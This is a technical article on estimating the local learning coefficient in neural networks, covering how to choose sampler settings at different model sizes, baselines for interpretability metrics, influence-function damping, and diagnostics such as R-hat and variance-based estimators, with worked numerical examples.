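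An informal experiment posted on an online forum in 2026 made this comparison with the toy model of superposition, a tiny network that must represent several features in two dimensions. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) had already developed a theory of how the LLC governs transitions in this model. The event of interest was a late jump in the effective rank of the weight matrix, from about 1.81 to 2. Only about a quarter of 20 runs with identical settings had a clean plateau followed by a jump. In those runs, the LLC was higher at the jump than at random points in the same run.

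The experiment then varied sparsity, the share of inputs in which a given feature is absent. At a sparsity of 0.3, the network keeps two features and no transition occurs. Yet the LLC drifted about three times as much over training as it did at 0.7, the setting used for the main runs. On this evidence, a large overall change in the LLC doesn't indicate a transition.

This evidence is limited because it comes from one toy architecture, and a quarter of 20 runs is only about five clean jumps. Even where there was "no transition", the network still had to learn its two features, and the LLC may have been tracking that correctly. The estimator could also explain part of the difference. Each feature is present in 70% of inputs at a sparsity of 0.3, against 30% at 0.7, so the loss is roughly 2.3 times as steep in directions that affect a single feature. At fixed sampler settings, this can raise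 the estimate without any change in the true LLC.

The result also doesn't contradict the narrower claim about turning points. To test that claim, researchers would need to choose a rule for detecting turning points, apply it to runs with and without transitions, and count the false alarms. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* offers some evidence in the LLC's favor. It studies grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data and generalizes only much later, and finds that LLC curves vary with how severe the delay is. This is more convincing than a single matched event, though it is still a correlation.

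### Small and large disturbances

A metric can pass any stability test by always returning the same number, and many sensitivity tests by returning random numbers. In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) test for both failures with a method they call MetaQuantus. They designed it for scores that rate explanations of image classifiers, where the correct explanation is unknown.

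MetaQuantus adds noise to the input image or to the model's weights. The noise counts as minor if the model's predicted label stays the same and as disruptive if the label changes. After minor noise, the metric's scores should have a similar distribution and rank explanation methods in the same order. After disruptive noise, the distribution should change and the scores should get worse. Each of these four criteria gives a number from 0 to 1, and the final result is their average.

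None of the ten scores that Hedström and colleagues tested on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, came close to 1. When they disturbed the weights, Pixel-Flipping averaged 0.77. Pointing-Game was very stable under minor noise (0.87 and 0.94) but hardly reacted to disruptive noise (0.10 and 0.03), and averaged 0.48. A metric that never changed would average about 0.5, so the average should always appear beside its four parts.

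Hedström and colleagues also use the method to choose a score's settings, and it could help choose settings for the LLC estimator too. If the localization strength were too high, repeated runs would agree closely on an estimate near zero, which would look reliable. Randomizing one layer would reveal the problem, because the estimate would hardly change.

*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) used this kind of large disturbance to test metrics meant to predict a network's accuracy from its weights alone. Randomizing different layers reduced accuracy by very different amounts, but in small networks the metrics had essentially no correlation with the size of the drop. In ResNet34, a larger image classifier, some correlations were higher, but the metrics' values still overlapped between layers that mattered for accuracy and layers that didn't.

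### Repeating the baseline at each size

Earlier work on one-layer transformers had found that auto-interpretability scores separated trained models from random ones. Heap and colleagues also found that randomized versions of the smallest Pythia models scored lower than the trained versions, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. A researcher who ran the baseline only on a small model would have approved a metric that fails on large models.

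The SAEs grew as well, from about 33,000 features for the 70-million-parameter model to 262,000 for the largest, because each dictionary had 64 features per dimension. The number of active features stayed at 32. The narrowing gap could therefore come from the estimator. Heap and colleagues varied the dictionary size eightfold on the 160-million-parameter Pythia, and the trained and randomized versions kept their relative order. This makes dictionary size a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out for larger models.

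For some metrics, we can calculate how the baseline changes with model size. To see whether an SAE finds the same features every time, researchers train it twice and measure how closely each direction in one dictionary matches its nearest neighbour in the other. Two random dictionaries also match to some extent, and their typical best match follows the same √(2 ln N / D) rule as the overlap between random features. With 32 dictionary directions per dimension, this chance match is about 0.36 for a model with 128 dimensions and 0.14 for one with 1,024. A similarity of 0.3 would therefore be no better than chance in the small model but about twice the chance level in the large one.

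Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, used a baseline of this kind on a small transformer and three Pythia models. In the small transformer, reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), but the similarity between dictionaries kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and reached 0.73, or 2.44 times the random level. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* likewise found dictionaries within 1.5% of the random level when reconstruction already looked finished. Sparse autoencoders for larger models often get shorter training runs because of cost, so their dictionaries could still be close to random even when reconstruction is good.

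Baselines can also differ between models of similar size. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) measured how well small groups of activation dimensions pick out features in three language models and in copies with random weights. The random copies scored well above the chance level of 0.5 because they preserve some of the similarity between input embeddings.

| Model | Trained | Random weights | Difference |
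|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 0.165 |
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0.193 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0.160 |

Mistral has the highest score, but Qwen improves most over its own baseline. Each random copy used only one seed, so it is unclear how much of the difference is noise. If a researcher required a score above every random copy, limiting false positives to 5% would need at least 19 copies at each size, all measured the same way as the trained model.

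That is practical for a quick score but not for every metric. A no-event baseline for the LLC would mean training another large model from scratch. Researchers can use less compute by comparing the LLC's change at the event with its changes over ordinary stretches of the existing run, as the toy-model experiment did with its random points. They have to choose those stretches before they see the LLC curve, or they may pick ones where the LLC changes little.

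## Choosing settings at a new model size and measuring how much they matter

In an LLC estimate, the inverse temperature nβ and the localization strength γ define the distribution that the sampler draws from, so changing them changes the estimate even with a perfect sampler. Step size, chain length and burn-in only affect how closely the draws match that distribution. At a new model size, a researcher can retune step size and chain length until the estimate stops depending on them. The estimate may never stop depending on nβ and γ, so the researcher needs a rule for choosing them that can be defended at every size.

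### A procedure for one new size

Before running anything, the researcher writes down what the estimate is for and how the settings will be chosen. The rule for choosing them shouldn't depend on the result anyone hopes for. One workable rule is to find a tenfold range of step sizes over which no chain diverges and the estimate varies by less than 10%, then use the middle of that range. A rule that favours smooth curves, or higher values for larger models, builds the expected result into the measurement.

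The next task is to sweep the step size over a logarithmic grid, because useful step sizes differ by factors. Nine values, each about three times the last, cover four orders of magnitude. The grid should be wide enough that chains hardly move at the smallest step size and diverge at the largest. Suppose the estimates at seven step sizes are 35, 90, 171, 180, 184, 260 and "diverged". The step sizes that gave 171, 180 and 184 span a tenfold range, but their estimates differ by only about 8%, so the rule picks the step size that gave 180. Smaller steps need proportionally longer chains. Otherwise, it will be unclear whether the step is too small or the chain is too short.

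The researcher then reruns the estimator at the chosen step size with γ and nβ three times higher and three times lower, adjusting the step size if chains fail. These runs are for measuring how far the estimate moves, not for choosing the best settings, and the published result should include that range.

Researchers should tune the estimator on only a few checkpoints and hold out others from early, middle and late training. If the chosen settings fail on a held-out checkpoint, that checkpoint joins the tuning set, and the researchers need new held-out checkpoints to test the next settings.

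Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, give an example of why confirmation needs fresh runs. They used SGLD to estimate how each training example affects a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training. They then reweighted the examples to reduce the model's preference for long, heavily formatted answers. In single runs, two candidate reweightings raised accuracy on the hardest test questions by 10.8 and 12.2 percentage points. Averaged over five seeds, the gains were 9.2 and 14.2 points, widening the gap between the candidates from 1.4 points to 5. They had also consulted a second benchmark while choosing, so they call it a validation benchmark rather than a held-out test.

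Sweeps on large models take a lot of compute. At 3.5 hours per estimate, testing nine step sizes on one checkpoint of the largest Pythia model that Urdshals and colleagues measured would take about 32 GPU-hours. Trying every combination of those step sizes with three values each of γ and nβ would take about 280 GPU-hours.

### The settings for nine Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues used γ = 300, nβ = 30 and four chains for every Pythia model, but varied the step size and chain length. The last three columns of the table are calculated from their settings, where s is the number of steps.

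| Model | Step size ε | Steps s | ε × parameters | εγs/2 | Share of full variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 0.001 | 200 | 14,000 | 30 | 100% |
| 31M | 0.0003 | 200 | 9,300 | 9 | 100% |
| 70M | 0.0003 | 200 | 21,000 | 9 | 100% |
| 160M | 0.0001 | 200 | 16,000 | 3 | 100% |
| 410M | 0.0001 | 200 | 41,000 | 3 | 100% |
| 1B | 0.00003 | 100 | 30,000 | 0.45 | 59% |
| 1.4B | 0.00003 | 100 | 42,000 | 0.45 | 59% |
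| 2.8B | 0.00001 | 100 | 28,000 | 0.15 | 26% |
| 6.9B | 0.000003 | 100 | 20,700 | 0.045 | 9% |

From the smallest model to the largest, the parameter count rises 493-fold and the step size falls 333-fold. Their product stays within a factor of 4.5 across the range, so the step size falls in roughly inverse proportion to parameter count. In plain SGLD, the noise added at each update moves the model a distance of about √(ε × parameters), where ε is the step size. This distance is roughly the same at both ends of the range, at 118 for the 14M model and 144 for the 6.9B model. As a first guess based on this pattern, a sweep for a model with 12 billion parameters could start around a step size of 0.000002.

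The value of γ was the same throughout, but this doesn't mean that the chains could reach equally far. In a direction where the loss is flat, the plain SGLD update is

w_(t+1) = w_t + (εγ/2)(w* − w_t) + noise

Each update closes a fraction εγ/2 of the gap to the trained value w*, while the noise adds a variance of ε. After s steps the variance of the draws is about

(1/γ)(1 − e^(−εγs))

When εγs/2 is well above 1, the exponential is negligible and the variance is about 1/γ. When εγs/2 is far below 1, the chain ends before the pull has much effect, so the variance is about εs regardless of γ.

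By this arithmetic, a weight in a flat direction typically ends up about 0.06 from its trained value in the 14M model, as γ = 300 implies, but only about 0.017 away in the 6.9B model. The effect on the LLC estimate is larger, because the loss rises with the square of the distance and a short chain spends most of its steps near its starting point. Averaged over the whole chain, a gently curved direction would add more than 20 times as much to the 14M model's estimate as a direction of the same curvature would add to the 6.9B model's.

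These figures are only illustrative, because Urdshals and colleagues used a preconditioned sampler, which takes longer steps for weights with small gradients. The real distances therefore differ between weights, and measuring them would require recording how far the weights moved. If the sampler did travel less far in larger models, this would lower those models' estimates and could help explain why all the estimates were in the hundreds. It would distort comparisons between checkpoints of one model less, because they share a step size and chain length.

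Models of similar size can have very different settings. For a reward model with nine billion parameters, Wang, Donoway and Murfet used a step size of 0.0000001, an nβ of 300, a γ of 50,000 and chains of about 3,000 steps. Their step size is 30 times smaller than the one used for the 6.9B Pythia model, their chains are 30 times longer and their γ is 167 times larger. Here εγs/2 is 7.5, so γ does set the reach, at about 0.0045 per weight. The two studies had different loss functions and aims, so neither choice is wrong, but someone who copied settings from the model nearest in size could get either.

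### A sweep with no plateau

In the γ sweep from *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, estimates for a single model varied by orders of magnitude along a log-linear trend that never levelled off. Researchers can therefore choose a step size by looking for a plateau, but they cannot choose γ that way.

The paper's explanation is that the volume the sampler can explore grows exponentially as localization weakens. The quadratic formula suggests a more specific reason. Every increase in γ raises the curvature cutoff, γ/(nβ), which removes more directions from the count if the network's curvatures span many orders of magnitude.

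The paper concludes from the sweep that exact comparisons with theoretical values are difficult and that comparisons between estimates need constant settings. It also recommends raising nβ before adding localization, because localization changes the distribution being sampled. Its own experiments nevertheless use localization, with γ = 5 and nβ = 30.

It also suggests estimating the LLC at several temperatures, plotting the results against 1/log(nβ), and extending the fitted line to 1/log(nβ) = 0. This removes the error caused by a multiplicity above 1, but not the effect of localization. The earlier quadratic model, with curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.001, has a true LLC of 1.5. With γ = 1, a perfect sampler returns 0.96 at nβ = 10 and 1.04 at nβ = 100. The line through those points reaches 1.12 at zero, still 25% too low.

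### What to hold fixed between sizes

The simplest policy is to hold every setting fixed, which leaves no room to tune toward a preferred result. This has worked on some families of small models. *Basin-Selection* kept its sampler settings constant while varying the width of a two-layer network that adds numbers modulo a prime p. The estimated LLC rose linearly with width, as the paper's formula ½K(3p − 1) predicts for a network with K hidden units. But these networks have 3pK parameters, so the predicted LLC is almost exactly half the parameter count. An estimator that counted a constant fraction of the parameters would have passed the same test.

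*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* describes a more demanding case, two-layer linear networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and r hidden units. Theory gives these networks an LLC of 100r − 0.5r². The squared term comes from degeneracy, and parameter counting would miss it. With fixed settings, the estimates followed a curve with terms of 87.3r and −0.43r². These coefficients are about 13% and 14% too small, but the curve has the right shape.

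Another experiment in the same paper shows how fixed settings can mislead. It fitted polynomials to inputs from three intervals, the widest from −1 to 1 and the narrowest from −0.5 to 0.5, and used the same sampler settings for all three. The true LLC is half the number of coefficients in every case, but the estimates were lower, and they fell as the interval narrowed. The paper attributes this to different coefficients producing the same function on a restricted interval, which is impossible because two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points.

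A likelier cause is the estimator's curvature cutoff. With evenly spread inputs, the curvature for the coefficient of x¹⁰ is proportional to the average of x²⁰, which is about a million times smaller on the narrowest interval than on the widest. Because the settings stayed the same, the estimator misses many more coefficients on the narrowest interval, where their curvature falls below the cutoff.

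Fixed settings may also take too much compute. The 14M model's step size would probably make chains diverge in the 6.9B model, so both would have to use the smaller step of 0.000003. Each chain would then need about 4,400 steps for εγs/2 to reach 2, the point at which the variance is 98% of its final value. That many steps would be easy to run on the small model but would take roughly 155 GPU-hours per estimate on the large one.

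A second policy is to hold the physical perturbation fixed, so that the sampler disturbs each model by a comparable amount. Suppose typical weights are 0.05 in a small model and 0.01 in a large one (invented figures). With γ = 300, flat directions spread by about 0.058 in both, which is 1.2 times a typical weight in the small model but almost six times a typical weight in the large one. Limiting the spread to a tenth of a typical weight would require γ = 40,000 for the small model and γ = 1,000,000 for the large one. The *Bridging* paper reports this problem in Pythia-1B, where standard localization moved weights by several times their own magnitude.

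Disturbance is better measured as distance relative to weight size than as a rise in loss. The LLC estimate is nβ times the average rise in loss, so if γ were adjusted until sampling raised every model's loss by 0.1, every model would have an estimate of 3 at nβ = 30. Relative distance avoids this circularity, but a network can rescale its weights without changing what it computes, and the rescaled network would then get a different γ.

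The third policy is to retune everything at each size. It has the best chance of giving accurate absolute values if the selection rule has passed known-answer tests at several sizes. Deep linear networks need different step sizes at different scales, so using one step size throughout would have made those tests fail. But nβ and γ change what the estimator measures, so a researcher who can choose both at every size can produce almost any trend.

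Combining approaches makes more sense than using any of the three alone. The researcher retunes step size, chain length and burn-in at each model size until the estimate no longer depends on them, but sets nβ and γ by the same rule at every size, keeping either their values or the relative displacement constant. Running both rules on a few models shows whether the conclusion depends on which one is used.

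For some uses, researchers can avoid measuring at every size. Wang, Donoway and Murfet used about 2,000 GPU-hours to compute the effects of training examples on a 9B model, then reused the resulting weights on two other models from the same family without sampling them. Accuracy on the hardest questions rose by 16.0 points for the 2B model and 13.6 points for the 27B model, compared with 14.2 for the 9B model. For a model of similar size from another family, it rose by only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6.

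### Tuning the sampler itself

With a constant step size, a long SGLD chain has an average error roughly proportional to ε. Its random error has a variance proportional to 1/(εs), because shorter steps produce more similar draws. The expected squared error is therefore about

a²ε² + b/(εs)

where a and b depend on the model. This is smallest when ε³ = b/(2a²s), so the best step size shrinks with the cube root of chain length. A chain eight times as long should use steps half the size. A researcher who lengthens the chains but keeps the old step size will mostly get a more precise version of the same biased answer.

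The first term also suggests a correction. If the bias is proportional to ε, we can extrapolate to a step size of zero by running the sampler at ε and ε/2, doubling the second estimate and subtracting the first. For a quadratic direction in which each update closes a fifth of the gap, the two estimates are 11.1% and 5.3% too high, and the extrapolated value is 0.6% too low. The correction works only if both chains are long enough to spread out fully, and it magnifies random error.

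Researchers can also compare samplers using general statistical scores such as the kernel Stein discrepancy, which measures how far a set of draws is from the intended distribution, using only the draws and the gradient of the log density at each one. They can run many settings briefly, discard the half with the worst scores, and continue the rest for twice as long. This uses most of the compute on promising settings and selects them without using the LLC.

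The discrepancy has drawbacks for neural networks. Computing it exactly takes a gradient over the whole dataset at every draw, and it becomes less sensitive in high dimensions. If every chain stays close to its starting point, the draws won't show the regions the chains missed. A good score also applies only to the chosen nβ and γ. It is therefore best to test the discrepancy first on deep linear networks, where the researcher can check whether the settings that score best also give accurate LLCs.

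Preconditioned samplers have other settings that a step-size sweep can miss. *Patterning in Practice* describes a version in which the running average of squared gradients starts at 1, and an adjustment for the short history makes it even larger during the first steps. For a weight with negligible gradients, the formula gives a step size of about ε/10 at first, about 1.2ε after 100 steps, and eventually 10ε. A chain of 3,000 steps spends most of its time near the final value, but a chain of 100 steps would never get close to it. Cutting a chain from 100 steps to 50 reduces the distance it moves such a weight by about 40%, compared with about 30% in plain SGLD.

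### Damping in influence functions

Choosing the localization strength γ is much like choosing the damping constant δ in an influence function. For a quadratic loss with curvature matrix H, a perfect sampler's draws have covariance (nβH + γI)⁻¹. Factoring out 1/(nβ) leaves (H + (γ/nβ)I)⁻¹, which is the inverse in the influence formula with δ = γ/(nβ). The scores in *Patterning in Practice* are covariances between losses across such draws, so under this approximation they are influence scores with a damping constant of 50,000/300, or about 167, before any effect of preconditioning.

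Damping can change which training example looks most influential. Suppose example A acts through a direction of curvature 1, where the product of the two gradients in the formula is 1, and example B acts through a direction of curvature 0.001, where the product is 0.01.

| Damping δ | Influence of A | Influence of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 9.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.10 |

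B looks nine times as influential as A at the lowest damping and about a ninth as influential at the highest.

Some researchers set δ to a tenth of a layer's average curvature. This adapts δ to each model, but it can damp directions of equal curvature by different amounts. Suppose a layer has 10 directions of curvature 1 and 990 that are almost flat. Its average curvature is about 0.01, so δ is 0.001. A larger layer with the same 10 steep directions and 9,990 flat ones gets a δ of 0.0001. For a direction of curvature 0.0005, damping leaves a third of the undamped influence in the smaller layer and five sixths in the larger one. The extra flat directions therefore change the scores even though they do nothing for the model's predictions.

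Damping (δ) can be tested directly, unlike γ, because influence scores predict what happens when the training data change. The researcher retrains the model on, say, 50 random halves of the data and measures the behaviour of interest each time. For each δ on a logarithmic grid, the researcher then predicts the result for each half by adding up the scores of the examples in it. The researcher chooses the δ whose predictions have the highest rank correlation with the measured results and checks it on a fresh set of halves. All values of δ can share the same retrained models, since δ affects only the predictions. With 50 halves, a correlation of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.13, so small differences in correlation between values of δ mean little.

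Retraining fifty times is practical for a small model but not for a large one. Wang, Deng and colleagues, whose work on data attribution found the threefold effect of damping, also propose a way to choose δ without retraining. Researchers can instead choose δ on small models as a multiple of average curvature, then check it at the new size with a few retrainings. These are most informative when two candidate values of δ pick different sets of most influential examples. The researcher can then retrain without each set in turn and see which removal changes the behaviour more.

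*Patterning in Practice* reports a targeted test of this kind, although it doesn't compare settings. The reweighting had lowered accuracy by 44.1 points on a set of harmless questions that sounded alarming. Wang, Donoway and Murfet suspected that the cause was 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the preferred one was much longer. When they reset the weights of those pairs to 1 and retrained, the drop in accuracy shrank to 13.3 points.

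### Reporting settings uncertainty beside sampling error

The error bar on an LLC estimate usually comes from differences between chains. It shows how much the estimate would change if the same procedure were rerun, but not how much it would change with another reasonable γ. In this invented example, a researcher estimates the LLC at two checkpoints of one model. Every estimate has a standard error of 6, and the researcher decided in advance that any γ from 100 to 1,000 would be defensible.

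| γ | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 310 | 390 | 80 | 1.26 |
| 300 | 205 | 262 | 57 | 1.28 |
| 1,000 | 120 | 155 | 35 | 1.29 |

A report that gave only the middle row would put A at 205 ± 6. A fuller report would give A as 205, with a standard error of 6 from sampling and a range of 120 to 310 from settings. The two figures should stay separate because the three values of γ aren't random draws, so combining their spread with the standard error would produce a number with no clear meaning. Running 16 times as many chains would cut the standard error to 1.5 but would not narrow the range.

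B's LLC is higher than A's at every γ, and even the smallest difference is about four times its standard error of 8.5. The ratio is also nearly constant, so "B is a little over a quarter higher than A" is a reasonable summary. But the absolute values change enough with γ to affect whether a checkpoint passes a fixed threshold. If a safety rule required an LLC below 250, both checkpoints would fail at γ = 100, only A would pass at γ = 300, and both would pass at γ = 1,000.

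It also helps to report how large a mismatch in settings would explain the result. A tenfold increase in γ lowers A's estimate by a factor of about 2.6, so a γ about 1.8 times too high for A would be enough to create the gap with B. How strongly a given γ constrains a model probably doesn't differ that much between two neighbouring checkpoints, but it easily could between two models of very different sizes.

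The ranking depends on A and B having the same γ. If they were models of different sizes and the researcher had retuned γ for each, any value in A's column could be paired with any value in B's. A's estimate could then be as high as 310 while B's was as low as 155, and the researcher could no longer tell from the estimates which model had the higher LLC.

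## Checking a run when the true value is unknown

Nobody knows the true LLC of a language model, so researchers have to judge a run by its own output and by other measurements of the same model. The table lists six checks, starting with those that need the least extra computation.

| Check | Extra computing | Warning sign | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss trace | None | Loss keeps rising, drops below its starting value or spikes | Directions the chain has barely explored |
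| Agreement between chains | None, with several chains | R̂ above 1.01 or effective sample size below 400 | Errors that all the chains share |
| Impossible values | None | Estimate below zero or above half the parameter count | Wrong values within those limits |
| Distance moved | Comparing weights before and after | Weights change by about their own size or more | Chains that stay close because they are too short |
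| Gradient-to-noise ratio | Recording the size of each term | Ratio too small for the chain's length | Slow directions, if a few others are steep |
| Second estimator | Many more loss evaluations | The two estimates move in opposite directions | Faults in the draws that both estimators use |

### Loss traces

A loss trace is a plot of the loss at each step of a chain. In a healthy run, the loss climbs from its trained value and then fluctuates around a steady level. If the loss is still climbing at the end, the chain is too short. If it drops below its starting value, the chain has escaped to a region of lower loss. Spikes suggest that the step size is too large.

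A slow rise in loss is hard to see in a noisy plot, so it helps to compare the average loss in the first and second halves of the retained draws. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* did this for 20,654 estimates on single components of Pythia-1B, and the average was higher in the second half for 90.5% of them.

### Agreement between chains

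If several chains have explored the same distribution, their losses should vary around the same level. The standard measure of this is R̂ (pronounced "R-hat"). To compute it, the researcher cuts each chain in half, so four chains give eight sequences of N draws each. With W as the average variance within a sequence and V as the variance of the eight sequence averages,

R̂ = √( (N − 1)/N + V/W )

If N is 100, W is 25 and V is 4, then R̂ is about 1.07. If each chain is split in half, R̂ also rises when a single chain drifts.

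Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, recommend using the draws only if R̂ is below 1.01, which is much stricter than the older limit of 1.1. They also found that the usual R̂ stays close to 1 when one chain in four has a third of the others' variance. Their improved version replaces the draws with their ranks. It also repeats the calculation on the draws' distances from the median to detect differences in spread.

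The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would give as precise an average as the chain's correlated draws. If single draws have a standard deviation of 7, the standard error of the average is 0.35 with an effective sample size of 400 and 2.2 with an effective sample size of 10.

Vehtari and colleagues recommend at least four chains and an effective sample size above 400. Some published LLC runs could hardly have met the sample-size threshold. Urdshals and colleagues took only 400 draws in total, including any burn-in, for each estimate on the larger Pythia models. *Patterning* (2026) used four chains of 300 draws for language models. For models that check whether parentheses balance, it used 5,000 draws per chain because larger steps tended to make the sampling unstable.

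### Why chains can agree on the wrong value

Suppose a model has a quadratic loss with 100 steep directions and 100 gentle ones, and localization is weak enough that a perfect sampler would give an estimate of 100. Each update closes 4% of the gap to the trained value in the steep directions but only 0.0001% in the gentle ones. The estimate uses the last 5,000 steps of four 10,000-step chains. The steep directions contribute about 51 and the gentle ones less than 1, so the estimate is about 52, roughly half the correct value.

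This run would pass every check so far. The gentle directions raise the loss trace by the equivalent of only 0.5 over the retained steps, while the trace fluctuates by about 7. R̂ would typically be about 1.005, and the effective sample size about 800.

The chains agree because they all start at the trained weights w* and have not run long enough to explore the gentle directions. Vehtari and colleagues explain that R̂ works best when chains start from widely scattered points, since agreement then suggests that the starting point no longer matters.

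For the LLC, a researcher could start some chains at w* and others at random points around it, with a spread of 1/√γ, where γ is the localization strength. The loss would tend to rise in the first group and fall in the second, so the estimate is more credible if the two groups' losses converge. In the example, they would stay far apart. The check works best with strong localization, because a random start far from w* could damage a real network too badly for the chain to recover.

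Chains can also agree on a distribution that the loss has hardly influenced. In some runs in *Bridging*, the chains passed both tests even though the draws depended almost entirely on the localization term. R̂ can show that chains sampled the same distribution, but the researcher must still decide whether nβ and γ define a useful one.

Statisticians have the same problem with other samplers. *On the use of a local R̂ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic* (Moins, Arbel and colleagues, 2022) describes diagnosing convergence as "an essentially unsolved problem". Its version of R̂ compares chains at each quantile of the distribution and detects some failures that other versions miss. *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions* (2026) shows, for a different family of samplers, that an inaccurate run has a real chance of passing a diagnostic computed from the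 draws alone.

### Impossible and implausible values

An LLC can't be negative or exceed half the number of parameters, but the upper limit is very loose for large models. For the largest Pythia model that Urdshals and colleagues measured, the limit is 3.45 billion. Their estimates are in the hundreds, so an estimate could be a million times too high and still be below the limit.

A more useful check is to divide the estimate by nβ, which gives the average amount by which sampling raised the loss. Urdshals and colleagues used an nβ of 30, so an estimate of 200 means an average rise of 6.7. A model that guesses uniformly among Pythia's 50,304 tokens has a loss of 10.8. If the trained loss were 2.5, an average rise to 10.8 would give an estimate of about 250. Estimates in the hundreds therefore suggest that the sampled models had lost much of what they had learned, which is hard to reconcile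 with a local measurement.

Negative estimates are easier to notice. The chain may have escaped to a region of lower loss, or the loss at w* may be inaccurate, since any error in it is multiplied by nβ. A third cause is that the checkpoint isn't at a minimum. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, demonstrates this with a loss that is a straight slope:

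L(w* + x) = L(w*) + g·x

Here g is the gradient and x is the displacement from w*. The sampler draws x with probability proportional to

exp( −nβ g·x − (γ/2)‖x‖² )

This is a Gaussian with variance 1/γ in each direction, centred downhill from w* at −(nβ/γ)g. The average change in loss is therefore −(nβ/γ)‖g‖², and multiplying by nβ gives the estimate:

λ̂ = −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ

With a gradient of length 0.1, an nβ of 1,000 and a γ of 300, a perfect sampler would return −33.

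Real losses also have curvature, which raises the estimate. When localization is strong, curvature adds about nβ/(2γ) times the sum of the curvatures, so the estimate is negative if nβ‖g‖² is more than half that sum. The gradient and curvature terms are both divided by γ, so raising γ further brings a negative estimate closer to zero but doesn't make it positive.

The same error can affect positive estimates. When Cai trained small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the average estimate rose from −15,513 before training to −3 after eight epochs and 15 after nine. Discarding only the negative values would keep the epoch-nine estimate, although the slope probably changed little in a single epoch.

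### Distance moved and gradient-to-noise ratio

To check how far the chain moved, the researcher divides the typical change in each weight matrix by the typical size of its weights. A ratio near or above 1, as in some of the Pythia-1B runs, means the sampled models are no longer close to the trained one. The researcher does this for each matrix separately because a single average can hide a matrix that moved too far. A small ratio can also be a bad sign, because if the weights moved much less than 1/√γ even in flat directions, the chain probably ended before it had spread out.

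The gradient-to-noise ratio compares the size of the gradient term in each SGLD update with that of the random noise. Suppose a chain has settled in a direction where the gradient and localization together pull it a fraction f of the way back to its center at each update. That pull is typically about √(f/2) times the noise. Settling takes roughly 1/(2f) steps, so a chain of s steps can have settled in a typical direction only if the ratio of pull to noise is at least about 1/(2√s), which is 0.035 for 200 steps and 0.005 for 10,000. In *Bridging*'s main settings for Pythia-1B, the median gradient-to-noise ratio was about 0.00001 in runs of about 200 steps, so those chains were close to random walks.

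A ratio above the minimum is weaker evidence, because steep directions can dominate it. In the example with 100 steep and 100 gentle directions, they bring the overall ratio to about 0.1, far above the minimum. Small batches can also inflate the ratio by adding their own noise to the gradient. A more direct test is to repeat the run without the gradient term. If the loss rises by nearly the same amount, the estimate mostly reflects random movement.

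### A second estimator based on variance

The usual estimate relies on the excess loss of a draw having a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ). That distribution has variance λ/(nβ)², so multiplying the variance of the loss by (nβ)² should also give λ. Toru Imai proposed this estimator in 2019 and proved that it converges to λ under the usual assumptions of singular learning theory. It doesn't need the loss at w*, because subtracting a constant from the loss doesn't change its variance.

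The variance-based estimate is still sensitive to slope. For the straight slope above, the variance of the loss is ‖g‖²/γ, which gives an estimate of +(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ. This is the same size as the error in the mean-based estimate but has the opposite sign. A large negative mean-based estimate and a large positive variance-based estimate therefore suggest that the checkpoint is on a slope.

The mean-based and variance-based estimates normally differ slightly. For a quadratic loss, a direction that contributes p/2 to the mean-based estimate contributes p²/2 to the variance-based one, where p is between 0 and 1. In the earlier model with curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.001, a perfect sampler with nβ = γ gives a mean-based estimate of 0.75 and a variance-based estimate of 0.62. Almost all of the difference comes from the direction with curvature 1, where p is 0.5.

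Noise is a bigger practical problem. Researchers usually measure the loss at each state on a random mini-batch, so the measured loss varies even if the weights stay the same. If each evaluation has standard deviation σ and the researcher averages N evaluations per state, the noise adds (nβ)²σ²/N to the estimate. With nβ = 1,000 and σ = 0.002, it adds 4 with one evaluation per state and 0.25 with sixteen. Running the chain for longer doesn't reduce this error. The same noise averages out in the mean-based estimate, where one evaluation at each of 1,000 states would leave a random error of about 0.06.

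Cai's correction uses the differences between repeated evaluations at the same state, which come only from the batches because the weights don't change. The researcher computes the variance among the N evaluations at each state, divides it by N, averages over all states, multiplies by (nβ)² and subtracts the result. Cai proves that this gives the right variance on average for the states the chain visited, provided the evaluation batches are independent of one another and of the batches that drive the sampler. The correction works whether or not the chain has converged, but it can't correct for a chain that visited the wrong states.

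Cai first tested the correction on a one-parameter loss of w², where λ is 1/2, with nβ = 10,000, σ = 0.002 and 64 evaluations per state. The uncorrected variance gave an estimate of 6.83, close to what the formula predicts when noise adds 6.25. The corrected variance gave 0.58, and most of the remaining excess over 1/2 comes from the finite step size, as expected.

The same test shows that it is dangerous to fix negative mean-based estimates by using the lowest loss along the chain as the baseline. Doing so gave an estimate of 11, with an error of about 10, because the lowest of tens of thousands of noisy measurements was about 0.001 below the true minimum and that difference was multiplied by 10,000.

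For MNIST, Cai trained five networks for 100 epochs and ran five chains at each checkpoint. The table shows averages over the five networks.

| Epoch | Mean-based | Variance, uncorrected | Share due to noise | Variance, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3,161 | 3,084 | 55.1% | 1,385 |
| 40 | 253 | 801 | 77.5% | 180 |
| 100 | 373 | 559 | 59.2% | 228 |

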